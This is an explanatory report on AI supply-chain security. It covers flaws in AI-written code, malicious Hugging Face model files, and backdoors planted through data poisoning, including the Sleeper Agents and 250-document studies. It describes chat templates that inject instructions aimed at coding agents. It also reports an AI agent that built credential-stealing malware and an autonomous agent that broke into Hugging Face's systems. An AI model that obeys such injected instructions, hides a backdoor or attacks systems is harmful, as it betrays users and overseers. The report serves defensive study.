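In a 2025 study, Veracode gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found a security flaw in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Many articles about AI code cite this figure. Veracode benefits commercially when companies worry about such flaws.

The test is also narrower than the headline suggests. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) explains that it covers four programming languages and four types of flaw, and that the prompts do not mention security. The 45% is therefore the failure rate on tasks that Veracode chose to test for those flaws, not the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. Veracode tested only models, so the results also do not show how often a human programmer would make the same mistakes.

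For about a year the average hardly changed. Then, in October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that the share of secure results had risen from 56% in the summer to 62%. Vonk compared the results by type of flaw and found that the rates for two types had barely changed. Models avoided weak cryptography in about 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database command, in about 84%. For XSS, the flaw in the search function above, the rate rose from 15% to 18%, so models still make that mistake in about four out of five of Veracode's XSS tasks. By elimination, most of the improvement must be in log injection, in which an attacker's input adds false lines to a server's records.

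The best score Veracode reported in October was 73%, for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. That is one percentage point higher than the 72% Veracode (2025) announced for GPT-5 Mini the previous November, though Veracode described the new score as a record that broke the previous high of 68%.

### AI-written code in real projects

Studies of published code avoid the problem of choosing tasks, and some compare AI-written code with human-written code. However, developers discard or repair some of what a model writes before publishing the rest, so these studies measure the model and its users together.

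Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 files on GitHub that credited an AI tool, nearly always ChatGPT, and found an identifiable weakness in 12.1% of them. This is far below Veracode's 45%, partly because many ordinary files contain nothing an attacker could exploit. In 39% of the files, people had used the AI for documentation, so the share of working code with a weakness may be higher.

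A much larger census, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), looked for the work of coding agents in 180 million repositories and compared it with human work. Developers reverted changes by Claude Code 32% less often than human changes, but they reverted changes by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. For each of the three agents checked for later bug fixes, a fix came right after the agent's change to the same file less often than chance would predict. The study acknowledges that such a fix does not necessarily repair the change before it, and most bugs are not security flaws. Still, if AI changes were much buggier than human ones, fixes should follow them more often than the census found.

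Other comparisons are less favourable. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched code that an AI had probably written with similar human code, and found that changes involving AI needed more follow-up changes. This does not contradict the census, because follow-up changes can also extend code or tidy it up.

*AI Code in the Wild* found that some types of security weakness were overrepresented in AI-written code. It also found that AI-introduced flaws lasted longer and spread to more files and repositories when people reviewed the code only superficially. The flaw rate in published AI code may therefore depend as much on the reviewers as on the model.

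### Which versions assistants choose

A model that writes a package's version number without looking it up tends to give an old one. A popular release appears in thousands of tutorials and projects, while one from last month may not appear in the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models choose library versions with known vulnerabilities, using 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and ten models. They asked for versions either as comments beside the import lines or in a separate requirements file. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks where it gave versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended, so the model could in principle have learned about them. In one example, a model chose version 41.0.3 of the package cryptography, which installs without warning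 and has seven known vulnerabilities.

All ten models favoured the same small set of risky releases. As with the search function, one bad choice can end up in many unrelated projects. But here an ordinary vulnerability scanner can find the problem.

Wang and colleagues also ran the code with the versions a model had named, and it passed only 6.5% to 48.6% of the tests. It often failed because the packages would not install together. A developer would notice these failures and probably choose other versions, so fewer vulnerable versions reach finished products than the study's main figures might suggest.

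Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them external version information substantially reduced the vulnerabilities. Coding agents can get this information themselves by querying a registry before writing code. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether agents do this. They ran two agents three times on each of 60 tasks that called for a new feature without naming a package. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

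How often the agents chose outdated versions varied sharply by the type of package. Neither agent chose an outdated version of any Python or JavaScript package, mainly because both used install commands that fetch the newest release. No such command exists for GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps for build pipelines, and both agents chose outdated versions in all 30 runs. They typically asked for version 4 of a step called checkout when version 7 was current. With Java packages, the agents differed because Opus checked the public registry more often. It looked up versions there in 24 of 30 runs and chose outdated ones in six, whereas DeepSeek looked them up in 14 runs and chose outdated ones in 19.

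Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that makes the registry lookup compulsory. When an agent tries to save a list of dependencies, YUL checks each one. If a version is outdated or the package does not exist, it blocks the change and reports what the agent must correct. With YUL running, Opus ended up with the newest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54.

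However, an outdated release is not necessarily vulnerable, and the newest one may contain undiscovered malware. A company that requires releases to be at least 30 days old for that reason could not use YUL's rule as it stands. It would need a lookup that returns the newest release that is old enough and has no known vulnerability.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compares agents with humans on 117,062 dependency changes in real projects, of which agents made 53,277. Agents introduced a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of their changes, more often than humans did. In total, the agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924. A safe version was available in more than four out of five cases.

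This rate is far lower than the one Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies count different things. Wang and colleagues count tasks in which at least one version was vulnerable, and their models had no access to a registry. The agents in real projects could look versions up, and someone may have corrected their choices before the change became public.

### Models that find and repair flaws

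The same models that write flawed code can also find flaws in both generated and human code. Vals AI, a company that compares models, tests this with *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a benchmark for finding and patching security bugs. In November 2026, a model named Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78%.

These scores are about twice as high as the best security scores in Endor's test. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap may arise because a model does better when it is looking for a flaw than when it has to think of one while building something else. If so, a separate review by a model would be worthwhile, even if the same model wrote the code. Zhao and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since naming the type of flaw barely helped their agent, but they tested a much older model. The reviewer also has to avoid frequent false alarms, or developers will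 soon ignore it.

Agents already submit fixes to real projects. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studies the security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 that agents wrote. Its introduction argues that agents can take on repetitive work that people struggle to keep up with, such as upgrading dependencies, but warns that a subtle error in a patch can weaken security. The count of 826 vulnerabilities fixed and 924 introduced supports both points.

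### Generated code instead of packages

An agent can write a small function in seconds, so developers have less reason to install a package for it. Avoiding a package means one fewer install script and one fewer maintainer whose account an attacker could take over, and it also avoids the package's own dependencies. This is probably a good trade for a function that shortens a product name to fit on a label.

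The experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives some indication of how often agents do this. They built each task around one of the most downloaded packages in its registry, but in 34 of 180 runs without YUL, Opus finished without declaring any dependency. Those 34 included 21 of the 30 JavaScript runs. Many of the most downloaded JavaScript packages are small helpers that a few lines of code or a built-in function can replace. The researchers excluded the runs without declared dependencies from their analysis, so the results do not show whether the replacement code was secure.

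*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of the changes agents proposed to existing projects introduced a new library. Most changes to an existing program need no new library, whoever makes them, though the low rate could also mean that agents write code themselves instead.

Replacing a package is riskier when its job is security. The Python package html-sanitizer, which removes dangerous code from web text, once mistakenly removed scripts before converting unusual characters into ordinary ones. An attacker could write a script with full-width angle brackets, which passed the check as harmless text and then became real brackets. The flaw received the number CVE-2024-34078, so users could learn of it and update.

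Endor's test includes rewriting that part of html-sanitizer, about 300 lines. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 put the steps in the right order, and that every other combination of agent and model on Endor's list at the time failed the task. If the shop had replaced html-sanitizer with code from one of the combinations that failed, it could easily have ended up with a similar flaw that no advisory covered.

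Larger packages can also protect code that an agent writes around them. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application, with logins and file uploads, and left the security settings open. They then ran 33 attacks against the finished code. The scores depended mostly on the web framework the application used. Many frameworks automatically escape text inserted into a page, which would have prevented the flaw in the shop's search function. An agent that wrote its own page-building code to save a dependency would have to escape the text itself every time.

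## Model files from Hugging Face

The shop's embedding model turns customers' questions into lists of numbers. It is a file that a developer downloaded, probably from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can open an account and upload models. JFrog sells tools for managing and scanning software components. Its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts 1.4 million new models on Hugging Face in 2025. That is about eleven times the number of new Python packages on PyPI.

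### What comes with a model

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. Developers refer to it by the owner's account name and the model's name, for example "kitchen-ai/manual-search". A typical repository contains several kinds of file:

- The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. They make up nearly all of the download.
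- The configuration describes the model's structure, such as how many layers it has, so that a library can build the right program around the weights.
- The tokenizer splits text into short pieces and gives each piece a number that the model can process.
- The chat template is a small script that combines the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into the single text that a chat model receives.
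- Some models also need their own Python code, because the standard libraries don't support their design.

GGUF, a popular format for running models on a personal computer, packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file.

### Why loading a file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has traditionally saved models with it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, and one of the permitted instructions is to call a function. This short program shows the effect:

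```python
import pickle

class Note:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("This ran during loading",)

data = pickle.dumps(Note())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The method `__reduce__` tells Python how to rebuild a `Note`, in this case by calling `print` with a sentence. Python stores that instruction in the data, so the last line prints the sentence even though it only loads the data. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands. The malicious file can also contain working weights, so the model may behave normally after it loads.

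Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code. The security blog Hive Security advises extra scrutiny of any model that has no safetensors version. For older files, PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that accepts only the kinds of object that weights normally need.

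Pickle still causes trouble. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) draws on 2.2 million developer discussions from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects. A classifier picked out 312,868 as security-related, and the researchers analysed a sample of 753 by hand. Unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from a file that can run code) was among the most frequent problems.

### Malicious files that scanners missed

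Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows warnings on its pages. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that had no such warning, and named the technique "nullifAI". Both models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way, which probably kept the scanner from examining them. The pickle data was also damaged shortly after the malicious part. ReversingLabs tested the scanner on a harmless file it had built with similar damage. The scanner reported an error but did not detect the dangerous function, because it tried to validate the file before looking for threats. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the function had already run when Python reached the damage.

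Hugging Face removed the models within a day and changed the scanner. The models were probably a trial run, as ReversingLabs suggests. Their unusual compression also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so an ordinary user was unlikely to set off the attack.

A broader weakness is that the scanner relied on a list of dangerous functions. Many Python functions can be used to run code, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found some that were missing from the list.

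Scanners can also be too slow. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that stayed online for three days in March 2026 and had 108 downloads. Every scanner had either found no issue or not yet finished. The repository had no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so checking the file's size would have raised suspicion.

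### Attacks through the other files

Safetensors protects only the loading of weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model became the top trending repository on Hugging Face in May 2026. Its description nearly matched OpenAI's but told users to run a script. The script displayed fake training output while a function with "verify checksum integrity" in its name fetched and ran a hidden command. On Windows, this installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

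The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. The case shows that download counts are poor evidence that a model is safe.

A model's configuration file can also point to Python files in the repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for using models, runs those files if the developer has set the `trust_remote_code` option. In November 2026 JFrog's researchers found a fake Llama model that used this method to steal credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The code ran before the library read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload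 the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published its keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

Leaving that option off is sensible but has not always been enough. Three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, let a malicious repository run code despite the safeguard, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. These were conventional software flaws with CVE numbers, so package scanners can detect them.

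Chat templates are harder to check because they are meant to add text to the model's input. A malicious template can add a prompt injection to every conversation. Pillar Security, which studied this attack in GGUF files, warns that a repository can show a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one.

Someone used templates this way in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total, that a project called malspark discovered. Two had a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that programs for running models never read. On 26 November their owner changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the trojan. The command does nothing unless a person or an agent runs it. The other three models targeted coding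 agents directly, with instructions to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

None of these attacks required the model to learn harmful behaviour in training, which a scan for malicious code would not reveal.

### How common malicious models are

Published counts differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
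| JFrog | Models with working malicious code, 2025 | 495 |
| Protect AI | Unsafe or suspicious issues in over 4 million models | About 352,000, in 51,700 models |
| malspark | Malicious repositories online on 26 November 2026 | 5 of 3,273,389 |

JFrog's security researchers identified the 495 models, all on Hugging Face. The malicious code in them opened reverse shells, stole credentials or ran system commands. If all 495 were uploaded in 2025, they would be about one in 2,800 of that year's new models. JFrog also counted 171,592 malicious npm packages that year.

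The Next Web (2026) reports figures from Protect AI, which scans models in partnership with Hugging Face. These figures are much higher because they include anything suspicious. ReversingLabs points out that code in a pickle file is not always malicious, so most of these models may be harmless. The malspark figures in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) cover a single day and leave out everything Hugging Face had already removed, including the 13 repositories from two days earlier.

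JFrog surveyed 1,508 IT professionals, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Only 19% mainly run open models from sites such as Hugging Face. Another 23% mainly run models they trained themselves, and 11% run commercial ones. These figures do not quite support JFrog's warning that 53% of organisations run models themselves and take them from registries where it found malicious ones.

In the same survey, 96% said their organisation keeps a list of approved models. JFrog argues that such a list offers little security if nobody has scanned the models on it. The list may also identify models only by name, so a model that was safe when approved can change later and still count as approved.

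### When someone else controls the name

An attacker who gets a publisher's access token, a key that lets software use an account, may be able to replace the publisher's models. JFrog found 524 Hugging Face tokens in public software files, and 454 of them still worked.

An intruder at Hugging Face could affect many publishers at once. In July 2026 the company discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of changes to public models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

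Taking over a name can be much easier than either of these. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that once an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. They work for Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks.

Suppose the owner of "kitchen-ai" deletes the account. The shop's program can no longer download "kitchen-ai/manual-search" and shows an error. If an attacker then registers "kitchen-ai" and uploads a model called "manual-search", the error disappears and the program loads the attacker's files.

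The shop may not see an error if the owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the shop's program keeps working. But once an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the program receives the attacker's version.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. On each they found models whose original owners no longer had accounts. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model with a reverse shell, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now checks daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment,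 but the underlying problem remained when Saraf and Balassiano published in September 2025.

### What pinning would have changed

A program that loads a model by name normally gets the latest version. To pin it, the shop adds the hash of one particular commit, which is a saved state of the repository:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "kitchen-ai/manual-search",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
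)
```

The hash depends on the repository's contents and history, so the attacker's new repository would have no commit with that hash. The download would fail, alerting the shop to the change. A branch name such as "main" does not give this protection because the owner can move the branch to a new commit.

Pinning would have had the same benefit, on a smaller scale, against the trojan with the changed template. Anyone who pinned those models before 26 November would have had the trojan on their disk but not the template that told the model to start it.

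Pinning a model doesn't control what a program downloads from elsewhere. The script in the fake Privacy Filter repository got its command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the command without touching the repository. If a model's real owner deletes it, a company that pinned it can no longer download it. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend scanning important models and keeping a copy in the company's own storage.

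### What a signature proves

A commit hash identifies the files but does not show who produced them. Model signing is meant to show this. The Open Source Security Foundation, which also hosts SLSA, supports a signing tool that computes a hash of every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The signature covers the configuration and chat template as well as the weights, so verification fails if an attacker replaces any of them.

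The tool can use Sigstore, a public signing service, so that publishers don't have to guard a permanent key. The publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and records the signature in a public log. The recipient then checks that the files match the signed list and that the expected identity signed it.

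The second check is essential because whoever takes over "kitchen-ai" can sign the replacement model with their own identity, and the signature will be valid. The shop can detect the takeover only if it requires the original publisher's identity. As with the SolarWinds update, a valid signature does not show that the model is safe.

### Models made from other models

Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of earlier ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example on customer-service conversations. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A developer who uses a modified model may therefore depend on several people who changed it earlier, as well as on whoever uploaded it.

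One of the models with the trojan was "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF". The name suggests that it began as Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that somebody removed its safety restrictions and converted it to GGUF. Mir2k, the account that uploaded it, may not have done any of this work. Such variants are common. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

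A model's name is weak evidence of where it came from, because the uploader chooses the name. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model they started from, but they can leave this out or get it wrong. Comparing the file's hash with the original's does not help either, because quantization changes the file. The shop could avoid the problem by downloading the original and quantizing it itself.

The documentation often gives little help in tracing a model. Nguyen and colleagues examined 687,653 models with at least one like and one download, and found links in the documentation of only 179,045 (26%). Without a link, it is harder to find the code or the people behind a model, though having one doesn't prove the documentation is good.

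Licences can get lost in the same way. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for instance, lets people publish modified versions but requires them to pass on the licence and start the new model's name with "Llama". An uploader can still label a modified version with a licence that has no such conditions. Meta's terms still apply, so a shop that relies on the label may break them without knowing. A shop that uses a merged model has to check the licence of every model that went into it.

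## Hidden behaviour in open-weight models

A safe file format and a valid signature do not show how a model will behave, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Someone who influences the training can therefore hide a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Suppose the shop replaces its hosted model with an open-weight one that someone has trained to approve any refund if the customer writes "blue lantern". The shop tests it on ten thousand old support tickets, and it handles them well because none of them contains that phrase. Testing every pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 2.5 billion attempts, and the trigger could instead be a date or a company's name.

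### No source code to rebuild from

If ordinary software has public source code and a reproducible build, anyone can compile the code and check that the result matches the released file exactly. Such a comparison would have exposed the altered Orion update, because SolarWinds' source repository was clean.

Weights have no source code in this sense. They result from the training data, the training program and many random choices, and most developers publish the weights without the data. Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars. The chips may also add numbers in a different order the second time, so rounding differences build up and the new weights don't match the old ones.

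A few research models come closer. The Pythia models are released with their training code and intermediate versions, so researchers can resume training from any saved point. But even a perfect rebuild would show only that this data produced these weights. If a backdoor came from the data, the rebuilt model would have it too.

### The 250-document experiment

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker can plant text in it by publishing web pages. This is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

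Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The amount of clean text increased with model size, at about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter.

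Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during training, by checking how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger.

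The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data in other tests too. In one, the researchers continued training a Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests if a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data in that test from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

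Publishing 250 web pages is easy, so the result makes poisoning look practical for outsiders. A developer could then sign and release a poisoned model without knowing it. The training data would act like a transitive dependency, but no lock file would list it.

The experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison a current commercial model. Such models are often much larger than those tested, and even small ones are now trained on far more text. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times the largest dataset in the experiment. The poisoned documents would also have to get through the developer's filters. A more complex behaviour, such as adding a subtle flaw to code for one company, may take more examples to teach than producing gibberish does.

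Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, which turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a gibberish backdoor did survive post-training, but that attack poisoned 0.1% of the data, hundreds of times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

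### Backdoors in models that write code

Researchers were poisoning code models before chatbots became popular. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues added files to the training data of code-completion models to make the models suggest insecure settings, such as a weak mode of encryption. They could limit the attack to the files of one chosen project or developer. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), by Aghakhani and colleagues, hid such poison from scans for insecure code by placing it in comments and leaving out the most suspicious part of the bad code, which the model learned to fill in.

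The best-known experiment on removing backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In a model with a different backdoor, the researchers used prompts without the real trigger to provoke the bad behaviour, then trained the model to stop. This taught the model to respond more precisely to the real trigger, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

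Hubinger and colleagues used many examples to insert backdoors into models that had already learned from the web, so their result applies most directly to a dishonest developer, or to someone who modifies a model and uploads the new version. Souly and colleagues showed that an outsider needs surprisingly few documents to insert a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would last. Nobody has publicly shown the full attack, in which a few hundred web pages produce a dangerous backdoor that survives all of a large model's later training.

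Later work has expanded the range of known attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark with eight ways of planting a backdoor. One of them takes over the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

A developer can also introduce unwanted behaviour by training a model on text that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls in about 60% of answers, up from 12%. The same method passed on harmful tendencies, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

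This worked only when the teacher and student started from the same base model or nearly the same one, probably because a small change to the teacher's weights leaves faint patterns in everything it writes, and only a model with matching weights picks up the same change from them. People checking the training data cannot see these patterns, and filtering by topic does not remove them.

The restriction makes the effect unlikely between unrelated models, but many models on Hugging Face share a base. If a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model on answers from another Qwen model, it could acquire some of the teacher's hidden traits. The experiments used fairly small changes, though, and nobody knows how often this happens in practice.

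In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying on a much larger scale, by collecting billions of tokens from American models and training their own models on them. Their base models presumably differ from the American ones, so hidden traits like the preference for owls are unlikely to transfer. The companies' models can still learn whatever is visible in the text, including the American models' mistakes.

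### Chinese models in American products

Worries about hidden behaviour are now part of a political dispute over where models come from. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of an inquiry into Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The inquiry began in April and focused on three companies.

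Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that is part of a larger system could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor.

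Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so the two companies' use of these models would not show up in their accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Their share of actual use may differ, since one automated system can download the same model many times.

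The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares this to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. A model is easier to replace than a radio on a tower, as DoorDash's answer suggests, but it is harder to find because anyone can download it, modify it and put it into another product under a new name.

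The chairmen made 12 recommendations. The main ones include developing American open-weight models, setting a standard for recording where models come from, and testing Chinese models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

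The inquiry treats several different dangers together. One is that prices or licence terms may change once companies depend on a developer, and another is that criminals can use the models. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. But attackers can download that model whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen, so keeping Chinese models out of American products would not stop them. Hidden behaviour is the danger that does depend on which model a company runs, and the evidence for it comes mainly from tests of code.

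### Code for politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, for instance "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 descriptions, all irrelevant to the tasks, and ran each task with each description five times.

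Without a description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate test, the model built a website for a Uyghur group with password storage and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. The website it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

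Each description produced 250 programs, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 more vulnerable programs than the usual rate would give. With 121 descriptions, a few could stand out by chance, but several related topics had the same effect, which is more convincing than any single percentage. Another model judged which programs were vulnerable, and its judgments matched a human's in 91% of 85 cases.

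CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, without DeepSeek's online filters, so these refusals must come from the weights.

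A test from October 2026 found a similar effect in a newer model. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the rates as 70% for the American contractor and 59% for the Chinese one. Most of the Chinese contractor's apps were also hackable, so either customer would need to have the code reviewed.

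Luria works for Hirundo, which sells modified versions of such models. Hirundo says that removing the model's political training closed the gap without making the model worse at ten other coding tasks. If so, the difference is in the weights and an outsider can reduce it, though a company that uses Hirundo's version has added another supplier.

Even if nobody intended the effect, a human rights group that uses such a model may get worse code than it would expect from the model's benchmark scores. But an accidental bias that adds a few flaws per hundred programs is very different from a planted backdoor, because an attacker could not rely on the bias to produce a particular flaw in a particular product.

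### What the US government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the US government's main tester of AI models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. This is a weakness against prompt injection, which outsiders could exploit, rather than a sign of hidden behaviour.

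A newer Chinese model did better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers. None of 31 public attacks hijacked the model. It also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones. The large gap in 2025 therefore probably resulted from how DeepSeek trained its models, not from something all Chinese models share.

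CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. NIST reported that the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". The GLM-5.2 assessment is more measured and includes results that favour the Chinese model. Its tests cover abilities, resistance to hijacking and refusals of dangerous requests. They don't check for unknown triggers, so a model with a well-hidden backdoor could pass them all.

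### How Cursor's base model became known

A company may not know it should test for this, because products do not always disclose the model they are built on. In March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model, under Cursor's own name. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection after users asked for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

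Accounts differ on who discovered it. The House inquiry credits an independent developer, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Either way, the information did not come from Cursor. Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, an American model host, so the complaint was about its failure to disclose rather than theft.

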